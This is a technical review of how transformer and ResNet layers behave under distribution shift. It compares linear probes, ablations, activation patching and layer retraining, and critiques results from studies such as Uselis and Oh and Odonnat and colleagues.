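# How transformer representations and layer use change under distribution shift

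## What distribution shift and layer use mean

A transformer is a neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vectors from the layer below. Today's large language models are transformers, and so are many image classifiers. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Accuracy usually falls under shift, but we can't tell from the drop alone where in the stack the problem arises. The model's vectors may never have contained the information needed for a right answer, or a late layer may have discarded it.

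Researchers inspect the layers one by one and often describe the results as showing which layers a model uses. That phrase covers at least three different measurements, which can give conflicting results for the same model on the same data.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A vision transformer does the same with small patches of an image. Write h_0 for these starting vectors and h_l for the vectors after layer l. Every layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the update to them:

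h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

Here f_l stands for everything that layer l computes. Applying the rule from bottom to top gives final vectors that are the sum of h_0 and one contribution from each layer. This running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, information that enters early stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it. The vectors also have the same number of entries at every layer, so the model's output head (the last step, which turns a final vector into a prediction) can also take a vector from an intermediate layer. The logit lens is based on this idea.

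In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) divide each layer into eight operations, which they call modules. A normalisation step rescales the vectors, attention lets each token take in information from other tokens, and an addition puts the result back into the residual stream. The other five are a second normalisation, a linear map that usually widens the vector, a non-linear activation function, a linear map back to the original width, and a second addition. The layer's update is f_l = a + Feedforward(Norm(h_(l−1) + a)), where a = Attention(Norm(h_(l−1))). Most studies that report a result "at layer 12" mean the residual stream after the second addition and don't examine the outputs of the other seven modules in that layer.

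Much of the evidence on distribution shift comes from ResNets, image networks that, like transformers, add each block's output to its input. But ResNets use local image filters instead of attention, and their representations change size from stage to stage, so a result about "late layers" in a ResNet may not apply directly to transformers.

### Kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y its label. The joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), and the 2022 review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* classifies shifts by which factor changes. In covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes. In label shift, which other writers call concept shift, only the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. The review calls a change in both factors full shift.

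Experiments on layers mostly use a rougher classification, which Uselis and Oh (2025) set out for images in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*. Input noise degrades the signal without changing the content, as when CIFAR-10-C adds fog, frost or motion blur to small photographs. Typos do something similar to text. A style shift keeps the classes but changes how the pictures look, for instance from photographs to silhouettes. A subpopulation shift changes the mix of groups. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has few blond men, so a hair-colour classifier can learn to rely on gender and then fail on blond men. The fourth type of shift changes the link between input and label. In Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, the tint predicts the label during training but is unrelated to it at test time.

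These kinds of shift overlap. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, put CelebA in the same category as a dataset with reassigned labels, while Uselis and Oh call it a subpopulation shift. Both choices make sense because, for a model that relies on gender to guess hair colour, a new mix of groups in effect changes how gender relates to hair colour.

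It also matters which two datasets differ. A modern model goes through pretraining, often finetuning, and then testing, and the data distribution can change between any two of these stages. Researchers who study layers also train a small classifier on top of the frozen model, and that classifier has its own training distribution. Uselis and Oh train theirs on the original data in some experiments and on shifted data in others.

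### Unknown training data, and difficulty as a stand-in

CIFAR-10-C clearly involves a shift, because its test images are deliberately corrupted. A shift is harder to establish for a large language model, because its developers have typically trained it on a huge, unpublished mixture of data, and outsiders cannot say which inputs that mixture covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. The 2022 review uses the term "assumed shift" for studies in which researchers assume, without checking, that the training and test data differ. One of its examples is BIG-bench, a large benchmark that includes tests of generalisation for models whose training data are not public.

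"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is harder to define when a model is trained in several stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose calling an input OOD only relative to a named stage. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which pretraining may well have covered but instruction tuning did not. A wrong answer would then be a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of knowledge.

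One solution is to train the model oneself. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a corpus of GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no typos. They made every character its own token, so that a typo could not change how the text splits into tokens, and then introduced typos into a chosen share of the words. Misspelt words are therefore new to this model. However, a small model trained on simple stories may not behave like a system trained on much of the internet.

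For large models, many researchers vary the difficulty of the task instead. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) say they study difficulty, despite titling their paper *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, and they give the opacity of pretraining data as one reason why difficulty has no single formal definition. They vary the amount of reasoning, the number of wrong options in a multiple-choice question, the conflict between the prompt and what the model has learned, and the length of the context. In a small model that they train from scratch, they instead use unseen combinations of rules as a proxy for difficulty. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) calls problems above the training difficulty "out-of-distribution". That is a fair description relative to the post-training data, whose difficulty the experimenters set, but pretraining may have included plenty of harder problems. Odonnat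 and colleagues define the "transfer difficulty" of an image dataset as the average error of classifiers fitted on the models' final layers. This error will be high for a dataset far from the pretraining data, and equally high for a familiar dataset that is hard to classify.

Distribution shift is a relation between two bodies of data, so it is distinct from difficulty, which depends on the problem and who is solving it. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifting by 2 is no more complex than shifting by 13, but the 13-place version is common in text and the 2-place version is rare. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both much better at decoding the common version. A model can therefore do badly on a simple task if the task is unfamiliar. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized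 for reasoning* (2024), found that OpenAI's o1 was similarly sensitive to how probable the answer is as a piece of text. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. These models are now old, but the distinction between shift and difficulty does not depend on them.

Inputs can also be shifted by being easier than the training data. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) trained models on one difficulty level and tested them on others. It estimated difficulty from many models' results with Item Response Theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Performance fell as the gap between training and test difficulty widened, whether the test data was harder or easier.

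How much this matters depends on how a study measures difficulty. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) lists word rarity, perplexity (how badly a pretrained model predicts a text), and disagreement between human annotators among the common measures. Rarity and perplexity are close to measures of familiarity, so a study that relies on them comes nearer to studying shift than one that counts reasoning steps. Some manipulations change both difficulty and familiarity. When Jin and colleagues raise the number of answer options from ten to twenty, the question gets harder, but its format also becomes unusual, and the results cannot separate the two effects.

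### Three things that "using a layer" can mean

The most common measurement uses a linear probe to test what can be decoded from a layer. A researcher freezes the model, records the vectors at layer l for many labelled inputs, and fits a linear classifier, Wh_l + b, to predict the label from them. If the probe does well on fresh inputs, the label is decodable at that layer, meaning that a weighted sum of the vector's entries is enough to recover it. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a probing study, includes the caveat that its probes show that a signal is present without showing that it plays a causal role.

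For a causal claim one has to interfere with the model. In an ablation the researcher removes a component, for example by setting a module's output to zero or by skipping a layer so that h_l = h_(l−1), and checks whether the answer changes. Activation patching is more delicate. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, give language models short stories about family relations that end with an unfinished sentence of the form "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". They then change one relation in the story, say from brother to father, so that the right answer changes from brother to uncle. They run both versions, and finally rerun the changed story with a single vector, at one layer and one token, copied in from the original run. Let d be the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one. The recovery is then

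(d_patched − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed)

with negative values set to zero. A recovery of 1 means that the copied vector brought the original preference back in full, and 0 means that it did nothing. Repeating this over layers and tokens shows where the altered word still matters and by which layer its effect has reached the end of the sentence. The score makes sense only for stories where the change flips the model's answer in the first place, so Curth and colleagues keep only those.

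The remaining measurement identifies which layers need retraining to restore performance. Lee and colleagues retrained a single block of a network on a small labelled sample of shifted data, with the rest frozen, and compared the results across blocks. Retraining the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new subpopulations, and the last layer for changed labels. They worked mainly with ResNets and used a vision transformer for two of the datasets.

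The best block to retrain can be one whose behaviour the shift did not change. The CIFAR-Flip dataset, for example, contains ordinary CIFAR-10 images with the labels reversed, so that class 0 becomes class 9 and so on. The images come from the same distribution as before, and the network processes them exactly as it did. The last layer is still the best one to retrain, because the new label assignment is easiest to learn there.

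### A worked example

A toy model with two layers illustrates the differences. It sorts images into two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each image has a colour c and a shape s, each of which is either +1 or −1. Colour matches the label in 90% of training images and 50% of shifted images, while shape matches it in 75% of images in both sets. Given the label, colour and shape are independent.

Suppose that layer 1 produces h_1 = (c, s), where c represents colour and s represents shape. Layer 2 adds the update f_2 = (0, −s), which removes shape and leaves h_2 = (c, 0). The output head then predicts the label from the sign of the first number. Removing shape does not reduce accuracy on the training data, because colour is right three times as often as shape when the two cues disagree (0.9 × 0.25 against 0.1 × 0.75). On shifted images, colour is right only half the time, so the model's accuracy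 falls from 90% to 50%.

| Classifier | Fitted on | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | training images | 50% |
| Probe at layer 1 | training images | 50% |
| Probe at layer 1 | shifted images | 75% |
| Probe at layer 2 | training images | 50% |
| Probe at layer 2 | shifted images | 50% |

Probes fitted on shifted images reach 75% accuracy at layer 1 and 50% at layer 2, so the intermediate layer is more useful under shift. The model has not started to use its layers differently, however. On both training and shifted images, reversing the colour entry in h_1 always reverses the answer, while reversing the shape entry never changes it. Layer 2 was already discarding shape before the shift, but only under shift did this reduce accuracy. The second row of the table shows that the choice of probe data also matters. A layer 1 probe fitted on training images learns to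 rely on colour, as the model did, and scores 50% on shifted images even though layer 1 contains the shape information.

Training a new output head cannot help, because h_2 contains no information about shape. Retraining either layer alone can raise accuracy to 75%. Layer 2 can learn the update (s − c, −s), which puts shape where the head reads colour. Alternatively, layer 1 can learn to produce (s, c), and the old layer 2 then cancels the second entry as before and passes shape to the head. An experimenter who retrained one layer at a time would therefore rate the two layers equally good places for a repair, although only layer 2 had discarded information.

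## Probing each layer of a classifier on shifted test data

In the toy model, a late layer discards shape, and only a probe on the earlier layer can recover it. Researchers disagree about how often trained networks do this. In 2022, one group reported that the vectors entering the output head usually contain enough information to handle shifted data. Uselis and Oh challenged that view in 2025 by fitting a classifier at every layer and often getting better results from an earlier layer.

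### Last-layer retraining

The 2022 claim comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The paper's main example is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. In 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, the bird appears on its usual background, so a network can score well by relying on the background. To detect this, researchers compute accuracy separately for each combination of bird type and background and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy.

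A ResNet-50 trained on such pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. So it had learned to recognise the birds, but the background affected its predictions. The network's score for a class on a full picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

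If the problem is only how the head weights the cues, a new head should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the rest of the network and fitted a new head, which is a linear probe on the penultimate layer, using a small, shifted dataset with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The method also helped BERT, a language transformer, which went from 55.6% to 70.1% at detecting toxic comments. On a version of Colored MNIST where colour predicted the class perfectly during training, a small network went from 0% to 77.3%.

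Later work has qualified these results on last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and concluded that the retrained model can still be susceptible to spurious correlations. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of groups in the retraining data. They found significant gains only when the groups were better balanced than in the original training data, so most of the benefit comes from the balance. A fair comparison between layers must therefore use the same data for every probe.

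On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got 93.1% by retraining only the last layer, 90.7% by retraining the last block, and 35.6% by retraining everything from scratch. These results don't show whether earlier layers contain more useful information, because the balanced dataset is small (about 500 images for the last-layer version) and a larger part of the network is harder to train on so little data.

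### Intermediate layer classifiers

Uselis and Oh freeze publicly available trained networks and fit a linear probe, which they call an intermediate layer classifier, at each layer. They use labelled validation data from the shifted distribution to choose the best layer, along with the probe's learning rate and regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They then discard the layers above the chosen one and test what remains on shifted data. They exclude the penultimate layer from the choice because a probe there amounts to last-layer retraining, which serves as the baseline. The gain from the best intermediate layer over this baseline can therefore be negative.

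The experiments come in two settings, which differ only in the data used to fit the probe:

| Setting | Network trained on | Probe fitted on | Layer chosen on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | original data | shifted data | shifted data | shifted data |
| Zero-shot | original data | original data | shifted data | shifted data |

The names "few-shot" and "zero-shot" are a little misleading. The few-shot setting can use all the shifted data set aside for probes, sometimes thousands of images. The zero-shot setting still needs labelled shifted examples to choose the layer.

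Two of the datasets are CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, its 100-class counterpart. Both follow the approach that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used to build a corrupted version of ImageNet in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Uselis and Oh treat each of 19 corruption types as a separate shift, fitting probes on half of its images and testing them on the other half. They use only the strongest of five severity levels, so these experiments can't show whether the best depth changes with severity.

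### Results with probes fitted on shifted data

With ample shifted data, the best intermediate layer beat the penultimate layer by these margins, in percentage points:

| Dataset | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA (worst group) | +6.3 | not reported |

MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with more than one misleading cue. The ResNets improved on all four datasets, while the vision transformers hardly changed.

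The best layers were often close to the top of the network. Uselis and Oh divide a ResNet-18 into eight layers below the head. The ResNet's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% at layer 5, 75.7% at layer 6, 70.8% at layer 7 and 70.3% at layer 8. The vision transformer's accuracy peaked at 76.0% one block before the end and was 74.7% at the final block. The transformer's last block was therefore nearly as accurate as the ResNet's best layer, and using an earlier block improved its accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the ResNet.

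Differences in layer width may confound the ResNet comparison. Layer 5 outputs 8,192 numbers per image and layer 8 only 512, so a probe on layer 5 has far more features to use. Uselis and Oh checked this by compressing every layer to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Layer 6 still led layer 8, by 4.7 points instead of 5.4. Width is therefore an unlikely explanation on CIFAR-10-C, but they did not run the check on any other dataset, including Colored MNIST, where the gain was largest.

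They also replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, in case the last layer stored the same information in a form that a linear probe could not extract. The ResNet's last layer improved by less than a point on either CIFAR dataset. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10-C, the best earlier block's lead over the last block doubled from 1.3 to 2.6 points, because the neural network probes helped the earlier blocks but not the last one. Linear probes may therefore slightly understate what a transformer's intermediate layers contain.

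The intermediate layers had a larger advantage on some datasets when shifted data were scarce. With at most 3% of the shifted data used for fitting, the margins were 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. However, Uselis and Oh used the remaining data as the validation set, so a probe fitted on 3% of the shifted examples came from a layer chosen on the other 97%. Someone with only a few labelled examples would have to use them both to fit the probe and to choose the layer.

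Gaps of a few points between layers can also partly reflect how well the last-layer baseline is fitted. In a separate comparison on MultiCelebA, Uselis and Oh report 79.6% for intermediate layers and 76.4% for last-layer retraining, a gain of 3.2 points, which is about half the figure in the table. The intermediate-layer score is almost the same as elsewhere in their paper, so the gain seems to be smaller mostly because the last-layer probe was better. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that the last layer is sensitive to how it is fitted. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with tuned regularisation and 87.7% without any.

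The 2022 claim that retraining the last layer is sufficient holds up best on Waterbirds. With ample balanced data, layer 7 of the ResNet-50 reached 94.0% there and the penultimate layer reached 93.9%. On CelebA the difference was about one point. By "sufficient", Kirichenko and colleagues meant that their method matched more elaborate ways of training whole networks, which is weaker than claiming that no earlier layer contains more useful information. The ResNet results on Colored MNIST, CIFAR-10-C and MultiCelebA are evidence against the stronger claim.

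### Results with probes fitted on the original data

The zero-shot gains on new subpopulations were larger. Here all the probes learned from the same unbalanced data as the network itself:

| Dataset | Penultimate layer | Best intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

These are worst-group accuracies for ResNets. On CIFAR-10-C, mean accuracy rose by about 2 to 5 points across several architectures, including a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100-C, it rose by about 3 points for a ResNet-18 and 1 for a vision transformer. Under changes of style, the gains were about 2 points on silhouettes and on images with conflicting shape and texture. They were 0.91 points on ImageNet-A and 0.34 on ImageNet-R, two collections of unusual pictures of ImageNet classes. On unshifted data, the last layer was generally the best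 or close to it.

The subpopulation results are surprising at first, because in the toy model a layer 1 probe fitted on training images relied on colour as the model did and gained nothing. For a probe fitted on biased data to do better at an earlier layer, the vectors there must lead it to rely less on the misleading cue. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer has become too specialised to the training data, possibly by memorising the few minority examples. Suppose a network has memorised its training pictures of blond men, so that their final vectors already lie among those of other blond people. A new head fitted on those vectors makes no mistakes on them, so training does not reduce its reliance on gender. At an earlier layer the same pictures may still be hard to classify, which pushes the probe towards using hair colour.

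### How far each layer moves under shift

To explain the gains, Uselis and Oh measured how far test images lie from training images at each layer. For a group g, such as blond men, let dist_l(A, B) be the average squared distance between the layer l vectors of images in A and those in B. The sensitivity score is

sens_l = |1 − dist_l(train_g, test_g) / dist_l(train_g, train_g)|

A score of 0 means that, on average, test images are as far from training images as training images are from one another. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, minority groups scored much higher at the penultimate layer than at intermediate layers. Uselis and Oh conclude that intermediate layers are less sensitive to distribution shift.

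That conclusion doesn't quite follow for subpopulations. The score compares training and test images from the same group, and the main shift in CelebA is in how common the groups are. Blond men in the test set need not look any different from blond men in the training set, but the network has been trained on only one of these sets. A high score may then be a sign of memorisation. The algebra points the same way. If V_train and V_test are the average squared distances of the two sets from their own centres, and D is the squared distance between the centres, the score equals

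|V_test − V_train + D| / (2 V_train)

The score is therefore high whenever the network packs its training examples tightly (a small V_train), even if the centre of the test images has not moved. This packing resembles neural collapse, in which each class shrinks towards a single point. However, Hill and colleagues found no strong evidence of full collapse within the usual length of training.

For corrupted images, Uselis and Oh also tested sensitivity to shift more directly. They measured how much each feature's distribution changed between clean and corrupted validation images, none of which the network had trained on. The changes were similar across layers but generally smaller in the intermediate ones, and layers with larger changes tended to have lower accuracy. This supports their explanation for corrupted images, but it is only a correlation across a handful of layers.

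### The effect of choosing the layer

The best of several layers has an advantage over a single baseline layer because it is chosen from more results. In the zero-shot experiments, Uselis and Oh tried nine combinations of learning rate and regularisation at every layer. For a ResNet, this gave nine validation results for the penultimate layer and 63 for the seven layers below it.

The problem is worse when the same images are used for both selection and testing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which is about training models for unseen kinds of data, calls this oracle selection and recommends that researchers label such results clearly. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), the 2020 paper found that most of the gains from specialised training methods on Colored MNIST vanished without oracle selection. *Rethinking the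 Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that oracle selection can inflate a score more when there is only one test domain. Uselis and Oh disclose that they used oracle selection for the ample-data results and the ImageNet variants.

We can roughly estimate how much luck could contribute to these gains. Suppose that seven layers are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and that we test each on 5,000 images, the number used for one CIFAR-10-C corruption. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5,000), or about 0.65 points. The highest of seven independent measurements would on average exceed the true value by 1.35 standard errors, or about 0.9 points. The real figure should be smaller, because all the layers are tested on the same images. Luck can't explain gains of 16.8 or 6.3 points, but the gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are small enough for it to matter.

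Someone facing a new shift may not know which layer to use. A simple fixed rule is to use the layer just before the penultimate one. On Waterbirds, this rule keeps nearly all of the zero-shot gain, reaching 86.7% compared with 79.4% for the penultimate layer. But for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C with ample shifted data, it gains only half a point, because the large improvement is one layer earlier. Uselis and Oh also found that the best layer for a given corruption on CIFAR-10-C was often not the best for the same corruption on CIFAR-100-C. Labelled examples from the new distribution are therefore important for choosing the layer, even in the setting called zero-shot.

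### From better probes to claims about the model

A probe at layer 6 creates a new classifier that lacks layers 7 and 8. Its accuracy shows that the label can be decoded at layer 6. Only ablation or patching could show that the original network relies on that information, and Uselis and Oh do neither. Kirichenko and colleagues come closer to testing reliance because they give the original network images with grey backgrounds and observe its output. Their result shows that the background affects the output, but not at which layer.

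The evidence for transformers is also limited. The largest gains and the distance-based sensitivity scores come from ResNets, and the vision transformers tested on Colored MNIST and CIFAR were small. The difference may arise because a ResNet-18 must compress its representation to 512 numbers by the last layer, whereas a vision transformer keeps the same width throughout. The compression test doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a probe can manage with 512 numbers chosen from an earlier layer. The network may still lose something useful when it makes its own reduction. Transformers may also behave differently when the test data are further from their training data. Odonnat and colleagues probed a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet data, as did *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), and both found that intermediate layers became more useful relative to the final ones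 as the apparent shift grew.

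## Probing pretrained models on data far from their pretraining

Many of the networks in the previous section had learned a single task. By contrast, a developer pretrains a general-purpose model on a large body of text or images, and other people later use its vectors for tasks the developer never considered. In most of the experiments below, a probe's training and test examples come from the same dataset, and the shift is between that dataset and the pretraining data. The probe has therefore been trained on examples like its test data, but the frozen model may not have been.

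### Middle layers of language models

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) scored vectors from every layer of several language models on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. *Does Representation Matter* (2024) had already reported an improvement of at least 2% across three architectures, also on 32 MTEB tasks.

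Only 10 of the 32 tasks in Skean and colleagues' study are classification tasks, where a probe can learn which directions matter. In the others, such as clustering documents or judging how similar two sentences are, the score depends on distances between the vectors. A final layer can do badly at these even if it contains all the necessary information, because vectors arranged for predicting the next word may place sentences with similar meanings far apart. The 16% figure therefore doesn't measure how much information the last layers lose.

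Skean and colleagues explain the advantage of middle layers by compression, which they measure with an entropy. Put the vectors of a prompt's tokens into the rows of a matrix Z, let λ_i be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, and divide each by their sum to get p_i. The entropy is

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy S is log n when n tokens have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, and 0 when all the vectors lie along one line. In Pythia, a family of transformers that predict the next token, S drops sharply in the middle layers. It stays high throughout BERT, which fills in masked words and can use the text on both sides. Skean and colleagues suggest that predicting the next token makes a model discard irrelevant detail in its middle layers, and that the vectors there strike a good balance between keeping information and removing noise.

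Skean and colleagues' own results only partly fit this explanation. In every architecture they tested, intermediate layers did better than the final one. That includes BERT, which has no deep entropy valley, and Mamba, a next-token predictor that isn't a transformer and has a fairly flat entropy curve. So intermediate layers can do better without the valley. The researchers also found strong correlations between entropy and task scores, but they computed these across the layers of a single model, where any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to be correlated.

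The MTEB tasks range from tweets to medical preprints, but Skean and colleagues did not estimate how much each one differs from the models' pretraining text. They came closest to testing distribution shift when they replaced some tokens in Wikipedia passages with random ones. In Pythia, this raised entropy mainly in the first few layers. They measured only entropy in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the middle layers were more useful for the altered text.

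*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) compared 31 language models on 30 MTEB tasks, tracking how the main directions and nearest neighbours of their representation vectors change from layer to layer. It found differences between architectures and between tasks that the final layer alone does not reveal.

### Autoregression or unfamiliar images

An autoregressive model learns by predicting the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Nearly all large language models learn this way, so it is hard to tell from them whether autoregression affects the layer at which accuracy peaks. Skean and colleagues therefore turned to vision transformers, which developers train in several ways, and probed five of them on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of labelled photographs. In the four that were not autoregressive, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. In AIM, which predicts the next patch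 of an image, accuracy peaked earlier. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregression was "the driving factor".

In March 2026, *Layer by layer, module by module* proposed a different explanation. The pretraining data of these vision models included ImageNet, so Skean and colleagues had tested them only on familiar pictures. The paper's experiments used an 86-million-parameter vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, without autoregression, and probed it on 11 other datasets. On photographs of flowers, the final layer was about as good as any. On CIFAR-10, the late layers did worse than the middle ones, and the gap widened when the images had altered contrast or speckle noise. Finetuning on each dataset closed the gap, as the next section discusses. The paper's abstract calls distribution shift "the primary cause" of the decline in deeper layers.

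The results show that a vision model can have better intermediate layers without autoregression, but the claim about the primary cause is harder to support from one model. The paper also has no direct measure of shift and ranks the datasets by the model's accuracy after finetuning. Noise hides detail in an image, so accuracy on noisy images would probably be lower even for a model pretrained on many of them. Among the datasets with the highest accuracy, the ranking depends on tiny differences. In a later version of the experiment, Odonnat and colleagues report finetuned accuracies of 99.15% on the flowers and 99.02% on CIFAR-10.

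### Separate gains from layers and modules

Later in 2026, Odonnat and some of the same co-authors published a much larger study. It contains over 144,000 probe evaluations, about 90,000 of them on vision models and the rest on language models. The 15 vision models have between 22 million and 7 billion parameters and come from four families:

- ViT, trained on labelled pictures;
- DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained without labels to give different crops of an image similar vectors;
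- AIMv2, trained autoregressively on images paired with text.

Odonnat and colleagues tested these on 18 image datasets. They also tested nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged each input's vectors over its image patches or text tokens and fitted a linear classifier to the averages.

They probed the outputs of all eight modules in every layer. Let acc(l, m) be the test accuracy of a probe on module m of layer l. The baseline is the usual choice, the residual stream after the final layer, and the gain at any other location is

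g(l, m) = acc(l, m) − acc(final layer, residual stream)

They use g to define three quantities. The layer gain is the largest g when the probe stays on the residual stream and only the layer varies. The module gain is the largest g when the probe stays in the final layer and only the module varies. The joint gain is the largest g over all combinations of layer and module. For example, the DINOv2 model with 307 million parameters has a baseline accuracy of 59.6% on Quickdraw, a collection of quick hand drawings. Probing the model at its best location gives 68.0%, so the joint gain is 8.4 points.

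None of the three gains can be negative, because the baseline is always one of the options. All three involve oracle selection, and in a model with 24 layers the joint gain is the best of 192 results, so luck can inflate it much more than it could with the handful of layers that Uselis and Oh compared. For an accuracy of 80% on 2,000 test images, the same rough calculation as before gives an upward bias of up to about 2.4 points. The three corrupted CIFAR-10 sets among the 18 datasets have test sets of this size, so a joint gain of one or two points on them is little evidence of a real improvement. Luck can't explain the gain of 8.4 points on Quickdraw, which has 34,500 test images.

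Luck also can't explain the large gains from choosing the best module in vision models. Across the range of results, these gains were at least as large as those from choosing the best layer, even though there were only 8 modules to choose from, compared with 12 to 40 layers. Choosing both together raised the gain to as much as about 10 points.

### Gains on harder datasets

Odonnat and colleagues then asked whether the gain depends on how far a dataset is from the pretraining data. They could not measure this distance directly, so they used transfer difficulty, defined as the baseline's average error, as a proxy. Its rank correlation with the joint gain was 0.87. Gains were mostly small on easy datasets such as Flowers102 and CIFAR-10, and large on hard ones such as Quickdraw. They interpret this as evidence that the choice of layer and module matters more the further a dataset is from the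 pretraining data.

This correlation could be high even if distance had no effect. On Flowers102, the 307-million-parameter DINOv2 model has a baseline accuracy of 99.6%, so it can gain at most 0.4 points, while a harder dataset leaves more room for improvement. Also, difficulty is 100 minus the baseline accuracy, and the gain is the best accuracy minus the baseline accuracy, so anything that lowers the baseline raises both.

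The relationship between gain and difficulty depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a share of the baseline's errors. Odonnat and colleagues publish accuracies for one model of 307 million parameters in each of the four families. When these four models are pooled, the rank correlation between gain and difficulty is 0.82 if the gain is in percentage points, close to the 0.87 for all 15 models, but −0.64 if the gain is the share of errors removed. RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells with 1,139 classes, is the hardest dataset and also seems very unlike ordinary photographs. Probing at the best location roughly doubles accuracy there (from 4.8% to 10.2% in DINOv2) but removes only about 5% of the errors. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images and one of the easiest datasets, it removes 44%.

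The second measure has its own bias, because dividing by the number of errors makes gains look larger on easy datasets, where errors are few, and smaller on hard ones. But the change of sign shows that the 0.87 depends heavily on the choice of scale, so it is weak evidence about distribution shift. A better test would measure distance without using the probes' accuracy, for example by the similarity between a dataset and the pretraining images.

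The experiment on corrupted images has a stronger design. Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with five types of corruption at severities 1, 3 and 5. The classes and original pictures stay the same, so only the corruption changes. As severity increased, the joint gain rose and the best location moved to an earlier layer. The rise in the gain is hard to interpret for the same reason as before, because the baseline has more errors to correct at high severity. The change in depth is harder to dismiss, since a lower baseline would not obviously move the best location earlier.

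However, the corrupted images in this experiment differ from both the pretraining data and the clean images used to fit the probe. An earlier layer might perform better because its vectors contain more information about corrupted images, or because a classifier fitted on clean images transfers better at that layer. Uselis and Oh separated these possibilities by fitting probes on corrupted images, and found that vision transformers gained little from earlier layers.

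### More pretraining and smaller gains

If unfamiliar data are the problem, models that have seen more images should gain less from a change of probe location. Odonnat and colleagues compared the four vision families by the number of image tokens, or patches, that they processed in pretraining:

| Family | Image tokens processed | Images processed | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
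| ViT | 0.25 trillion | 1.3 billion | 15.7% |
| DINOv2 | 1.75 trillion | 1.9 billion | 12.1% |
| AIMv2 | 3.15 trillion | 12.3 billion | 10.8% |
| DINOv3 | 3.90 trillion | 4.1 billion | 7.6% |

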